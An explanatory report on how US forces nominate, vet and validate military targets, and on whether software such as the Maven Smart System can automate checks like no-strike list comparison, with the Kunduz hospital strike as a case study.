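# Whether automated cross-checking can scale target validation alongside target nomination

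## How military targets are nominated, checked and approved

Targeting means deciding what an armed force will attack, in what order and by what means. In the US military, analysts and staff officers propose a target and build a file on it, other staff and sometimes outside agencies check the file, a lawyer gives advice, and a commander approves or refuses. Software now does more and more of the proposing, because it can pick out vehicles and buildings from far more imagery than people could review. That has put pressure on the checking, which still depends largely on experts reading files.

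Most of what outsiders know about the US procedure comes from two Joint Chiefs of Staff documents. *Joint Publication 3-60* (September 2018) covers the whole cycle, from a commander's aims to the assessment of damage after a strike. *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction of some 230 pages, gives working details such as who votes on a target, what they vote on, and how quickly. The instruction is marked "For Official Use Only" and reached the public through a disclosure that Aftergood (2016) reported that November in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*. Its August 2018 successor does not seem to be public. The open pages of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCS Directives Library* carry only directives with unrestricted release, and readers need military or government access for the others. *Joint Publication 3-60* also appears to have no later edition in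 open circulation, so the forces may have since changed their rules in ways that outsiders cannot see.

The Joint Chiefs define a target as something that performs a function for the enemy. It may be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment, an organization or something virtual, such as a website. Aftergood quotes an example from their instruction in which a terrorist network is the adversary, not a target, but a front company that ships weapons for the network is a target. Function matters for checking because a file can give a building's exact coordinates and still be wrong about the target, for example if the building stopped being a barracks years ago.

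### From nomination to candidate target

In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a US joint command, which combines forces from several services, notices trucks calling at a warehouse at night and concludes that the enemy stores rocket motors there. The command enters the warehouse as a "target development nomination", with satellite images and other supporting evidence. Any combatant command, service or supporting agency can submit one. US officers also use the word "nomination" for a step near the end of the process, when part of the force puts an approved target forward for attack in a given period. The argument over AI is mostly about the first kind.

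Staff then create an electronic folder for the warehouse and a record of it in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the military's register of foreign facilities. The same database holds the no-strike list of places, such as hospitals, schools and embassies, that international law or the rules of engagement protect from attack. A place can lose that protection, generally because the enemy has begun to use it for military purposes, and commands should update the list continuously.

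Analysts next fill in the folder until it meets a minimum standard of detail, and the command then runs an independent review. The reviewers check that the folder is complete and properly documented, and they send a weak one back with reasons. Once the folder passes, the warehouse goes on the candidate target list. The process has not yet required anyone outside the command to ask whether the warehouse really contains rocket motors.

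### Vetting

In their 2016 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff define vetting as an intelligence function that makes operations less risky. It consists of "assessing the accuracy of the supporting intelligence" and using that assessment to decide how much confidence to place in the file's account of the candidate target.

The command sends its request to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyzes imagery) and the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications). It may invite other agencies, but it does not need their votes. The agencies review nine elements of the file, including the sourcing and the warehouse's location, function and significance within the enemy's wider system. Each agency then votes within its own discipline. It can concur, concur with comments, disagree and give its reasons, or abstain. The four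 main agencies enter their own votes in MIDB. The agencies do not consider whether an attack would be wise or lawful, and nobody may alter the intelligence in the file during the session.

The rule on abstention makes the record more informative than a single mark of approval. An agency that lacks the expertise or the intelligence to check the claim should abstain and put that fact on the record. If an agency does not answer, the command must record its vote as not received, rather than as an abstention, and tell whoever will validate the target. A commander who opens the record on the warehouse might therefore learn that the imagery analysts agreed, the National Security Agency had no intelligence on it, and the CIA never replied.

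Corroboration is support for a claim from a second source that did not get it from the first. An intercepted call about rocket motors would corroborate the satellite images of the warehouse, but a report based on those same images would not. The voting rules make corroboration more likely because each agency votes from the intelligence it produces itself, but they do not guarantee it. If the analyst based the nomination on intercepts from the National Security Agency, that agency's agreement partly repeats evidence already in the nomination.

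The agencies normally have ten working days to respond, and a vetting session should cover about twenty targets. A command can request expedited vetting, which shortens the limit to 48 hours, but it has to give a specific reason, such as an imminent window for the attack, and can't just cite "operational necessity".

Vetting is also the step that a commander may skip. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed this but advised against it, writing that the importance of vetting "cannot be overstated". In 2018 they called vetting "an optional process" that should not be required for every target. They wanted to keep it for targets that had a high risk of being mischaracterized or that civilians and enemy forces might both be using. They reasoned that if agencies had to vet everything, they would have too little capacity left for the risky cases. The agencies' responses inform the commander about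 risk and uncertainty, but the commander keeps the authority to strike a target they vote against.

This rationing makes sense if someone can tell in advance which files are likely to be wrong, but it misses mistaken files that look ordinary. If the warehouse looked like an ordinary military depot, its file might never go to the agencies, even if the trucks were delivering flour.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) no longer refers to vetting because NATO considers it a national responsibility. The doctrine therefore provides no common vetting standard for allied forces.

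### Validation and approval

Validation comes next and is an operations and legal function. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define it as the step that ensures all candidate targets "meet the objectives and criteria outlined in the commander's ..." and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when a force may open fire).

A legal adviser recommends whether the command may treat the warehouse as a valid target and what restrictions should apply. The joint force commander makes the decision or delegates it to a general or admiral, typically the director of operations. Staff record the result in MIDB. If the warehouse is approved, it goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list with a note of what the restriction is, who imposed it and why, how long it lasts and who may lift it. Otherwise, staff remove the warehouse from every target list for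 that plan and sometimes add it to the no-strike list.

Unlike vetting, validation is compulsory. Commands may compress or rearrange the procedure to suit their timelines, but a candidate does not become a target until an authorized person has validated it. Neither step can replace the other, because they answer different questions. In vetting, the agencies assess whether the warehouse holds rocket motors, while in validation the lawyer and the commander consider whether, if it does, the force may attack it and has good reason to. When a command skips vetting, the legal advice rests on a claim that perhaps only the command's own staff have examined. Those staff include intelligence officers. In a formal reservation to the NATO doctrine, the United States stated that its own doctrine requires intelligence, operations and legal staff to review targets. But the intelligence officers may work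 for the same command that nominated the warehouse.

Being on the joint target list makes the warehouse valid only for planning. To have it struck, a component of the force, such as the air component, nominates it from the list for a particular period. A board merges and ranks the nominations from all the components, and the commander approves the resulting joint integrated prioritized target list. This approval is the second validation, for engagement, and the commander should take account of current conditions around the warehouse when giving it.

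Planners meanwhile work out which weapon would destroy the warehouse, how many they need and where each should land. Trained and certified staff use a standard method to prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm the strike would do to nearby civilians and civilian objects. The commander may not base the decision on this estimate alone, but if the estimate exceeds the limits set for the theater, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Once the commander has assigned forces, crews plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the damage.

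A target may be struck months or years after its first file is created. Each command sets its own limit on the age of the intelligence behind a listed target. If the intelligence exceeds that limit, the target should come off the list and be vetted and validated again before it returns. Within the limit, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise vetting a target again only when someone has observed a significant change in its function, which requires someone to have been monitoring it. They ask for target lists attached to standing war plans to be reviewed at least every three years.

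### Deliberate and dynamic targets

The warehouse is a deliberate target. Staff prepared it in advance, and the force has either scheduled an attack or holds the target ready in case the commander calls for one. Dynamic targeting covers targets that a force did not select in the current cycle but now wants to strike, usually within the 24-hour period of operations already under way. Suppose a drone crew watches a truck leave the warehouse with what looks like a launcher under a tarpaulin. The crew and its supporting staff have to fix the truck's position, track it, decide whether and how to attack, and strike before it disappears.

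The Joint Chiefs of Staff let staff describe such a target in less detail than a deliberate one, and treat its file as complete once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for a strike. The 2016 time limits leave little room for formal vetting, since even the expedited 48 hours is twice the usual period of execution. A command can ask for a faster answer, but the realistic checks for the truck are those that the staff on duty can finish while it is moving. An automated comparison that takes seconds is most obviously appealing in this setting.

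The amount of checking behind a dynamic strike depends heavily on whether the force already knew about the target. If the commander suddenly wants the warehouse itself destroyed tonight, it is an unscheduled target, and the agencies' votes and the legal restrictions may already be in MIDB. The truck is an unanticipated target and has no such record.

### The Maven Smart System

US forces use the Maven Smart System, software built mainly by the data company Palantir, to combine intelligence, manage targets and plan strikes on a single map-based screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the US command for the Middle East was drawing on 179 data sources through the system in 2024. Computer-vision models search drone and satellite imagery and mark each possible target with a yellow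 box, and analysts are responsible for confirming or rejecting the label. In the Defense Department's public demonstrations, a user can then select a detected target, compare the available means of attack by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. A person can therefore reject a proposal when checking the label, choosing the target or ordering the strike. CSIS describes users as "validating" the AI's labels, but this is not validation in the Joint Chiefs' sense. It is only a small part of vetting, because confirming that a box contains a truck doesn't establish whose truck it is or what it carries. As CSIS recounts them, the demonstrations run from detection to strike order with no agency vote or lawyer in between, though demonstrations leave things out and commands may well handle those steps elsewhere.

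Software that multiplies target nominations helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the war in Iran. The argument for automating the checks is that the same software could also compare every nomination with the no-strike list, estimate casualties and search for corroboration, even for an ordinary-looking warehouse that no agency had time to vet. The objection is that these checks would draw on the same databases and images as the nomination, so if the records are wrong about the warehouse, the checks will repeat the error and clear it for attack.

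## How much checking work software can take over

Much of checking is finding an entry in a database or doing arithmetic, and software does both faster than people and without getting tired. If software takes over those steps, analysts have more time for the files that are really in doubt. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) argue similarly that once software does the tedious, mechanical parts of planning air strikes, staff can concentrate on oversight and review. The argument is good for the mechanical parts but weaker on how people will use the saved time, because a commander can also use it to strike more targets.

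### Lookups, calculations and judgments

Some questions about the warehouse can be answered by looking up a record, such as whether its coordinates match an entry on the no-strike list, whether the intelligence is older than the command allows, and whether the National Security Agency has voted yet. Anyone who checks the record properly will find the same answer.

People do get lookups wrong, often for mundane reasons. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staffs building the prioritized target list in Excel and PowerPoint, with separate copies at different commands because classification rules and poor communications keep them from sharing one. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still send aircraft to it. A single shared database would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't help when a building that should be on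 the no-strike list is missing from it.

Other checks calculate a quantity, such as the distance from the aim point to the nearest house or the number of people likely to be within range of the blast. Software can do the arithmetic correctly and still produce a bad estimate, for example if a town's population figures date from before half its residents fled.

Other checks require judgment, such as whether the warehouse holds rocket motors, whether a hospital has lost its protection, or whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable given the military gain. Two competent people can read the same file and disagree. Searching for corroboration is partly a lookup and partly a judgment. Within seconds, software can find every report that mentions the warehouse, but someone still has to work out whether two of those reports came from the same informant.

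Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can reliably choose weapons for a target, even though the task sounds like a calculation, and would leave it to experienced planners. They are much more confident that software can schedule the aircraft, a task that resembles the delivery problems FedEx and Amazon solve every day.

Large language models are also starting to be used for tasks that require judgment. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said that these models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. There seems to be no public test of how often such assessments are right about real targets. Better reasoning would also help only up to a point, because if a file contains only pictures of trucks arriving at night, neither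 a person nor a model can tell whether the trucks carry rocket motors or flour.

### Lewis's proposals at CNA

The most concrete proposals for automated checks predate the current language models. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) is by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, a research organization that advises the US military and had analyzed about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. The paper reports that US forces in Afghanistan assumed civilians died because they were near a valid target, when in about half the incidents the force had mistaken the civilians for the target.

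A collateral damage estimate assumes that the target is valid, so even a flawless one won't reveal that the man in the targeted car is a civilian. A no-strike list would catch the error only if the car were at a protected site, such as a hospital. These checks, which are the easiest to automate, would therefore have missed a large share of the Afghan errors.

Lewis and Ilachinski suggested starting with four alerts:

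- **Passers-by.** Drone operators often zoom in just before firing and lose sight of the surroundings. Object detection like Maven's could watch the wider area and warn them when someone walks into it.
- **Changes since the casualty estimate.** The estimate may be days or weeks old by the time of the strike, and Lewis and Ilachinski knew of no standard tool for checking whether it still held. Software could compare the images behind it with the latest ones and flag, say, extra vehicles outside a house.
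- **Swapped targets.** A crew following an enemy vehicle through traffic can end up following a civilian one. Software could warn that the vehicle on screen is no longer the original.
- **Protected symbols.** A red cross or red crescent is easy to miss through an infrared camera. Australian forces had already run field experiments on recognizing such symbols automatically.

These are sensible places to start because each task is narrow and most of the alerts depend on fresh imagery, which gives them some chance of exposing a mistake in an old file. The software also only issues warnings, so if it misses a passer-by, the crew is no worse off than before, provided nobody has come to treat the absence of a warning as clearance.

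Lewis and Ilachinski did not claim that the alerts would catch everything. Cameras can't see people inside buildings, a symbol may be too weathered to recognize, and an armed group may paint one on a weapons store. They applied their ideas to the US drone strike in Kabul of August 2021, which killed an aid worker whom the military had taken for a suicide bomber, along with members of a family in the courtyard. They thought AI could possibly have helped avert it. This is more convincing for an alert about people in the courtyard than for identifying the driver as an aid worker, which would have taken information about him that no object detector supplies. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, recounts that one member of the Maven team went much further and asserted that the ten civilians would have lived if Maven had reached military drones sooner.

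CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, a later summary of the work, identifies 12 pathways to civilian harm and again describes AI as good at specific, well-defined problems. In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski saw no militaries choosing equipment for its value in protecting civilians, which was a bigger obstacle than the technology.

### What the volume figures count

Much of the pressure to automate comes from the number of targets, and the published numbers count quite different things.

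Some figures count strikes. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, which according to CSIS was ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) gives a total of about 6,000 after ten days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 by day 38, which averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the opening rate. US commands keep target lists for standing war plans, so staff had probably prepared many of the first day's target files long before. The first-day total therefore does not show that anyone nominated and checked 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

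The reported rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind the system. According to GZERO Media (2026), she said Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterward. "Process" is vague here. It can't mean "strike", since US forces struck nowhere near 5,000 targets a day in Iran, and the figure doesn't show that staff fully checked or even formally proposed that many. CSIS, citing an anonymous NGA official, reports the same fivefold gain as an increase in targeting speed. Manson told Bateman that the language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision and do not find targets in imagery. If so, the gain comes in the steps where the checking happens.

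Figures from Ukraine are closer to a count of proposed targets. In 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find possible Russian targets and passed them as "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces, who decided what to hit. Kraus gives 70 on some days and a record of 267. Raw detections are far more numerous. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, spoke of millions a day.

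The best-known staffing figure comes from exercises. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The exercises ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, repeated the comparison and said that the smaller team had outperformed the older one. The comparison measures output per person, not mistakes, and firing at practice targets doesn't test whether a team would notice that a supposed barracks is actually a school.

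Probasco also reports that Army leaders want units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 made them all and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

### Maven's published accuracy

Fast software can still be wrong, and there is little public information about Maven's accuracy. When the project sent its first algorithms to Somalia, around the end of 2017, special operators disconnected them. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson attributes this to the software assessing every video frame separately, which made its labels flicker on and off, and marking everything in view. According to Kraus, more than half of the detections were wrong even after the operators began to find them useful.

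Press reports in 2024 said Maven had identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The training data was weighted toward deserts, and the success rate was lower elsewhere. Probasco describes soldiers noticing that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed and working with the developers to improve it.

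Those numbers are out of date. Computer vision has improved since, and the system that US forces used in Iran draws on more data and newer models. But officials have mostly published figures about speed. In 2025 Whitworth said that the delay in running Maven's models had fallen by 80 percent in a year and that the NGA had accredited two models under a new scheme for trustworthiness. Neither fact shows how often the models are wrong, and there seems to be no newer public comparison with human analysts.

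Recognition is a small part of vetting, but Lewis's alerts depend on it, because a detector that misses people can't warn a crew about them.

### An invented example

Suppose a command receives 1,000 nominations a day, and 50 of them are wrong. An automated check flags 90 percent of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the sound ones. An analyst needs two hours to resolve an alert or to review any file from scratch. These numbers are all invented to illustrate the workload.

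The check flags 45 wrong nominations and about 47 sound ones, so analysts receive about 92 alerts and spend 185 hours on them. Reviewing every file by hand would take 2,000 hours. The second column shows the results if nominations rise to 5,000 and nothing else changes.

| Per day | 1,000 nominations | 5,000 nominations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong nominations | 50 | 250 |
| Wrong nominations flagged | 45 | 225 |
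| Sound nominations flagged | 47.5 | 237.5 |
| Analyst hours spent on alerts | 185 | 925 |
| Analyst hours for full manual review | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong nominations cleared | 5 | 25 |

The saving is over 90 percent in both cases. Comparing the check with full manual review overstates the benefit, however, because US commands don't send every file to the intelligence agencies for vetting anyway. It is fairer to compare it with other uses of the same 185 hours. If analysts spent them on 92 files picked at random, they would find four or five wrong nominations, assuming they never missed one. By following the alerts, they find 45. Real staff would do better than chance by picking the riskiest-looking files, but the automated check also covers the ordinary-looking ones they would skip. This is a strong argument for having the check.

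It is a weaker argument for raising the number of nominations. Twenty analysts on twelve-hour shifts have 240 hours a day, enough to handle the alerts from 1,000 nominations with some time to spare. At 5,000 nominations, they would have about half an hour for each alert instead of two hours. Giving every alert two hours would take 77 analysts.

A command that can't find 77 analysts might make the check less sensitive. Suppose it then flags only 1 percent of sound nominations and catches 60 percent of the wrong ones. At 5,000 nominations, the work falls from 925 hours to 395, but the number of wrong nominations that the check clears rises from 25 a day to 100. Staff can see a backlog of alerts, but they don't see the extra errors until somebody finds them at a later step or after a strike. Setting the sensitivity therefore means deciding how much risk to civilians the command will accept,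 even though it may look like a technical adjustment.

The 90 percent is also the most optimistic number in the example, because a check that uses the same faulty records as the nomination will catch far fewer of the errors those records cause.

### Where the saved time goes

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in a March 2026 interview that before such software his people spent about 97 percent of their time getting data together and 3 percent analyzing it. CSIS quotes the remark, which is surely a rough impression and not a measurement. If it is right, and software halves the time spent gathering data, a staff saves 48.5 of every 100 hours. On a target that used to take 100 hours, it could spend the saved time on analysis, raising that from 3 hours to more than 50. Or it could keep the analysis at 3 hours and handle nearly twice as many targets.

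The software does not determine which of these happens. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the same choice in ammunition supply, where staff can use the time saved to respond faster or to review plans for longer. They favor this kind of software, which gives more weight to the risks they list. They warn that leaders may underestimate how many people and how much time difficult judgments still need, and that officers may cross-check less because they assume that the system "already cross-checks everything".

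The limited evidence suggests that much of the time saved has gone into volume. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that computer vision helped analysts sort through 40 percent more imagery in a year as they looked for potential targets. Officials advertise smaller cells, more decisions an hour and shorter times from detection to attack. In his speech, Whitworth described a targeting cell that cut its time from hours to minutes during an exercise. GZERO Media reports Manson's view that the process has become so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. Kraus raises the possibility that more efficient targeting will lead decision-makers to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk.

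None of this proves that the checks on each target have worsened. Forces fighting a large war would have struck many targets anyway, and an analyst who finds all the relevant reports on one screen may check a file better in ten minutes than a predecessor did in an hour. Speed can also protect civilians if a warning reaches a crew before they fire.

The number of people involved is falling, however. Manson, drawing on reporting from 2023 and 2024, told Hendrix that the designers of the Maven Smart System had counted six points in their decision cycle where a person was present, and that computers were replacing people at three of them. In May 2026 representatives of Palantir, Maven's main contractor, told the defense publication Janes that elements of the company's platform can be automated to the point where a person approves the target and the system connects sensor to weapon (Rozouvan,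 *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). Palantir's UK defense lead said that each military could decide how much to automate, within the law. A military that chose this arrangement could still require as many checks as it liked before the approval, but it would not need an analyst to run them.

Manson said the US military would have to disclose how long it now spends on each targeting decision, and how many separate sources it uses to corroborate each target, before outsiders could tell whether it was vetting targets adequately. Those two figures would also show whether the saved time has gone into checking.

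## Matching targets against no-strike lists

Software can compare a target's coordinates with a no-strike list in a fraction of a second, but the value of the result depends on how good the list is and on whether a warning reaches the crew before they fire.

*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is the most detailed public account of how US forces build the no-strike list. The Joint Chiefs may have replaced it since.

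### How a place gets on and off the list

Each regional command keeps a list for its own part of the world. Its commander approves the list and should name one officer, the No-Strike Coordinator, to manage it. Much of the information has to come from outside the command. If an aid organization opens a clinic one street away from the warehouse with the nightly trucks, for example, the military may learn of it from the organization itself, the State Department or an ally. Under the instruction, other government departments and allies are asked to report such places but are not required to. Inside the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), one division maintains data on places such as schools, embassies and religious sites, and the National Center for Medical Intelligence covers hospitals and clinics.

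A good report on the clinic gives its name, its coordinates and their accuracy, the outline of its perimeter, the number of staff and their working hours. Analysts then assign each site a five-digit code for its function, such as 43420 for a medical clinic, 49610 for a primary or secondary school or 77612 for a mosque. The codes fall into two categories. Category I contains the most sensitive places, including medical facilities, schools, embassies, places of worship, refugee camps, prisons and dams that could flood civilian areas. Category II contains other civilian places, such as housing, hotels, markets, stadiums, power stations and food stores.

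The distinction matters for automation because a command can generate a basic list by querying MIDB for a core set of codes, most of them from Category I, and adding others is optional. If the warehouse really holds flour, its code should be 58900, for food storage, which is in Category II and outside the core set. If the command used only the core set, its list would omit the warehouse even though the MIDB entry was correct, and an automated check against that list would clear the warehouse for attack.

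Analysts have to locate a protected place as accurately as they would a target, and record its center and corners. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rank the sources analysts may use, with stereo imagery at the top, and warn that coordinates from some coarser images are not accurate enough for automated casualty-estimation tools.

An analyst at the command verifies each new entry on the no-strike list, and the intelligence office responsible for that type of facility approves it and confirms the code. The DIA also looks for errors such as duplicate records, names that do not match their identification numbers, and inaccurate coordinates for city centers. If a place is in danger, the command can list it first and verify it later. When there is too much to do, analysts start with the areas around known targets. If they have no target list or designated area, they work by geographic priority. Among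 urban areas, they start with the national capital and end with towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

The rules for rechecking a place are looser once it is on the list. The Coordinator should review the list often, but commands may review only additions and deletions, on the grounds that the original entries were already verified. For casualty estimates, commands should use imagery less than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff add in a footnote that this does not set a standard for refreshing intelligence databases. The minimum information in a list includes the function code, the coordinates and how analysts derived them, but not the date when anyone last confirmed the entry, so an entry checked last week could look the same as one that nobody has checked for ten years.

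If fighters take over the clinic and store weapons in it, analysts keep the original record and add a second one with a hostile code. The command then takes the clinic off the no-strike list, puts it on a target list and documents the date and reason. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative may approve the removal. A force may attack without completing these steps if intelligence confirms the military use and the strike is urgent, or if troops are under fire from the building.

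If a clinic recorded as a weapons store shows no sign of returning to medical use after 12 months, commands should work with analysts to delete the protected record and leave only the target record. Intelligence staff should keep reviewing the site afterward. But if the doctors return in the fourteenth month and nobody notices, a search of the active records will show only the weapons store.

### The comparison itself

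Commands must compare their target and no-strike lists whenever either changes. They must also check every dynamic target against the no-strike list, and check each target against the latest version before an attack. The instruction describes displaying the list as a layer on the digital maps that staff use to manage a battle. Someone still has to notice when two symbols overlap, which software can detect instead.

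An automated comparison starts with the target's coordinates and, if available, its outline. The program adds a buffer around them and searches for protected outlines within it. If the target is inside a protected outline, the program should raise an alert that stops the process until a person resolves the conflict. If a protected place is only nearby, the attack may still be lawful, but the alert should send the case for a casualty estimate and perhaps a different weapon or angle of attack. If the search finds nothing, the program clears the target.

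The buffer should cover at least the distance at which the weapon could do harm, plus the possible errors in both sets of coordinates. If a weapon is dangerous up to 100 meters away, and the target's position could be wrong by 10 meters and the list's by 20 meters, the buffer is 130 meters. The program would then clear a target if the nearest clinic on the list is 150 meters away. But if the clinic's recorded position is wrong by 60 meters, the clinic could be only 90 meters from the target, which is within the weapon's range of harm.

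A wider buffer would catch that error, but the area to search grows with the square of its radius. Suppose a city has five listed places per square kilometer, scattered at random. A buffer of 130 meters would contain at least one of them for about 23 percent of targets, and a buffer of 300 meters for about 76 percent. Staff would have to resolve more than three times as many alerts, most of them about places the weapon could not reach.

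A cross-checking program has to measure distances to protected sites as well as match identification numbers. A hospital inside a military base can share the base's number and differ only in its function code, a suffix and usually its name. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want analysts to outline such a hospital as a separate facility and assume that it is protected unless someone confirms otherwise. The program therefore needs the hospital's outline, but the minimum no-strike list entry requires only a coordinate. If the hospital is large, an aim point on its outer wing could be more than 100 meters from that coordinate.

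### Five ways to miss a protected place

Some protected places are missing from the no-strike list. A clinic may have opened last month, a school may be in a small town that analysts have not reached, or a flour warehouse may fall outside the core codes. The program clears these sites as it would empty desert, and running it more often makes no difference. Fixing this requires new information, such as reports from aid organizations or outside map data.

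An entry can also have the wrong location. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which military databases still placed at its former address. Software can find some location errors by itself, for example when a hospital's coordinates fall in a lake or when two records with the same name are far apart. A wider buffer around each entry will allow for an error of 50 meters, but not for an embassy that has moved across town.

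A database may have a building's location right but its use out of date. If a barracks has become a school, as with the school that US forces struck in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, the program will measure every distance correctly and still clear the strike, because the school is still coded as a barracks. Software could flag records that nobody has confirmed for a long time, provided the database stores the date of the last confirmation. It could also compare old records with new imagery and refer any differences to an analyst, though physical changes such as a new playground are easier to detect from above than a change of tenant.

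Sometimes the no-strike list is right but the people choosing the target don't have the current version, like the planners with old spreadsheets. Automation is the obvious answer here, because a planning tool can query the current list whenever someone enters or moves an aim point, so no officer has to remember to check.

Even if the software finds a match, the warning may not reach the crew. Headquarters may be unable to contact the aircraft, or a message may sit unread while a strike goes ahead. Faster comparison leaves more time to pass on the warning, but someone still needs a working link and the authority to stop the attack. Storing a copy of the list on the weapon system would be safer, but that copy would start to go out of date at take-off.

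### One database for targets and protected places

The Joint Chiefs of Staff require commands to keep their no-strike lists in MIDB, alongside the target records. Both kinds of record use the same numbering system and function codes, so staff can compare them easily. When one command makes a correction, it is also available to the others.

Using the same database for nomination and cross-checking limits the errors the comparison can find. If an analyst nominates a school because MIDB still lists it as a barracks, the program reads the same entry, so its clearance is no further evidence that the building is a barracks.

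The result is different if somebody else has reported the school. If an aid worker sends in its coordinates, regardless of what MIDB lists there, analysts may create a second record. The outlines of the school and the barracks then overlap, and the program raises an alert. A check within one database can therefore be independent, but only if the protected record came from an independent source.

MIDB is also more than 30 years old and "manually intensive", according to Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*. OODA Loop's trade-press article *Updating Defense Intelligence Agency's Data Base* explains that analysts struggle to enter the large volume of available information into a database that is not automated, and that hundreds of other applications depend on its data. Engineers who replace the database have to test each of those connections.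 An automated comparison might take seconds, but it would still search entries that people have to type in and correct.

The DIA began developing a replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), in 2018. It should be able to collect and combine many more kinds of data, including text, imagery and intercepted signals. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that the old system could not meet current needs, but that the DIA had no comprehensive plan for involving the commands, services and agencies that would use MARS. The DIA had held workshops and town halls, but users had mixed views of them and were unsure how their comments affected which features the developers built first. GAO recommended that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence make sure the DIA produced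 such a plan, and the office agreed.

GAO's criticism covered the whole intelligence system, but it also matters for no-strike lists. The regional commands maintain the lists and know, for example, whether planners need building outlines or the date of the last check. If developers don't hear from them, the new database could be technically much better and still lack the fields needed for a reliable comparison.

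MARS then fell behind schedule. In October 2024 officials expected approval within weeks to run it on the Pentagon's secret-level network, but they expected it to be fully operational about a year late, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024). The program's chief later told Defense Daily that MARS was on track for early 2026 and that the DIA would retire MIDB afterward. If that schedule held, the DIA was still replacing MIDB with MARS, or had only just finished, when the war in Iran began.

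A new database does not by itself correct old entries. If the DIA copies a record that mislabels a building as a barracks into MARS, the error will remain. MARS would help more if software used its additional data to find unlisted schools and doubtful function codes.

### Kunduz, 2015

On October 3, 2015, a US AC-130 gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. That November, Gen. John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, said that 30 people had died. Doctors Without Borders (2016) put the death toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

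The MSF trauma center in Kunduz, Afghanistan, was on the no-strike list. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to several US and NATO recipients on September 29, after the Taliban captured the city. The coordinates were correct and staff had entered them properly in the database, according to the *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, which CENTCOM, the US command for the region, released after an investigation.

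According to Campbell's (2015) *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*, the gunship crew that attacked the hospital had taken off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, without its normal briefing or the no-strike data. Crews could usually receive missing information in flight, but the U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a set of training slides on the incident, records that the satellite link failed after take-off, which stopped the data transfer.

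The original emergency passed, and commanders sent the aircraft to support an operation in Kunduz instead. Afghan troops wanted help against a former intelligence headquarters they believed insurgents held, about 400 meters from the hospital. The ground force gave the crew the correct coordinates. By then the crew had moved to an orbit about eight miles away, after what they thought was a missile fired at them, and their sensors were less accurate at that distance. When they entered the coordinates, the system pointed to an open field. They looked for the nearest large building and found the hospital, which roughly matched the description of the headquarters.

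After the aircraft returned to its usual orbit, the same coordinates led to the right building, but the crew trusted the description instead. They had seen no hostile activity at the hospital, and at night they couldn't make out any sign that it was protected. One minute before firing, they told their headquarters at Bagram airfield that they were about to attack and gave the hospital's coordinates. The staff at Bagram had access to the no-strike list but did not realize that the coordinates matched an entry on it.

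This was mainly a failure to connect the list with the tools people were using. The crew had no copy of the list, and at Bagram the comparison depended on somebody recognizing a set of numbers. Campbell identified a "lack of a single system to vet proposed targets against the no-strike list" as a contributing factor, though not the cause of the strike, and said his command had made corrections.

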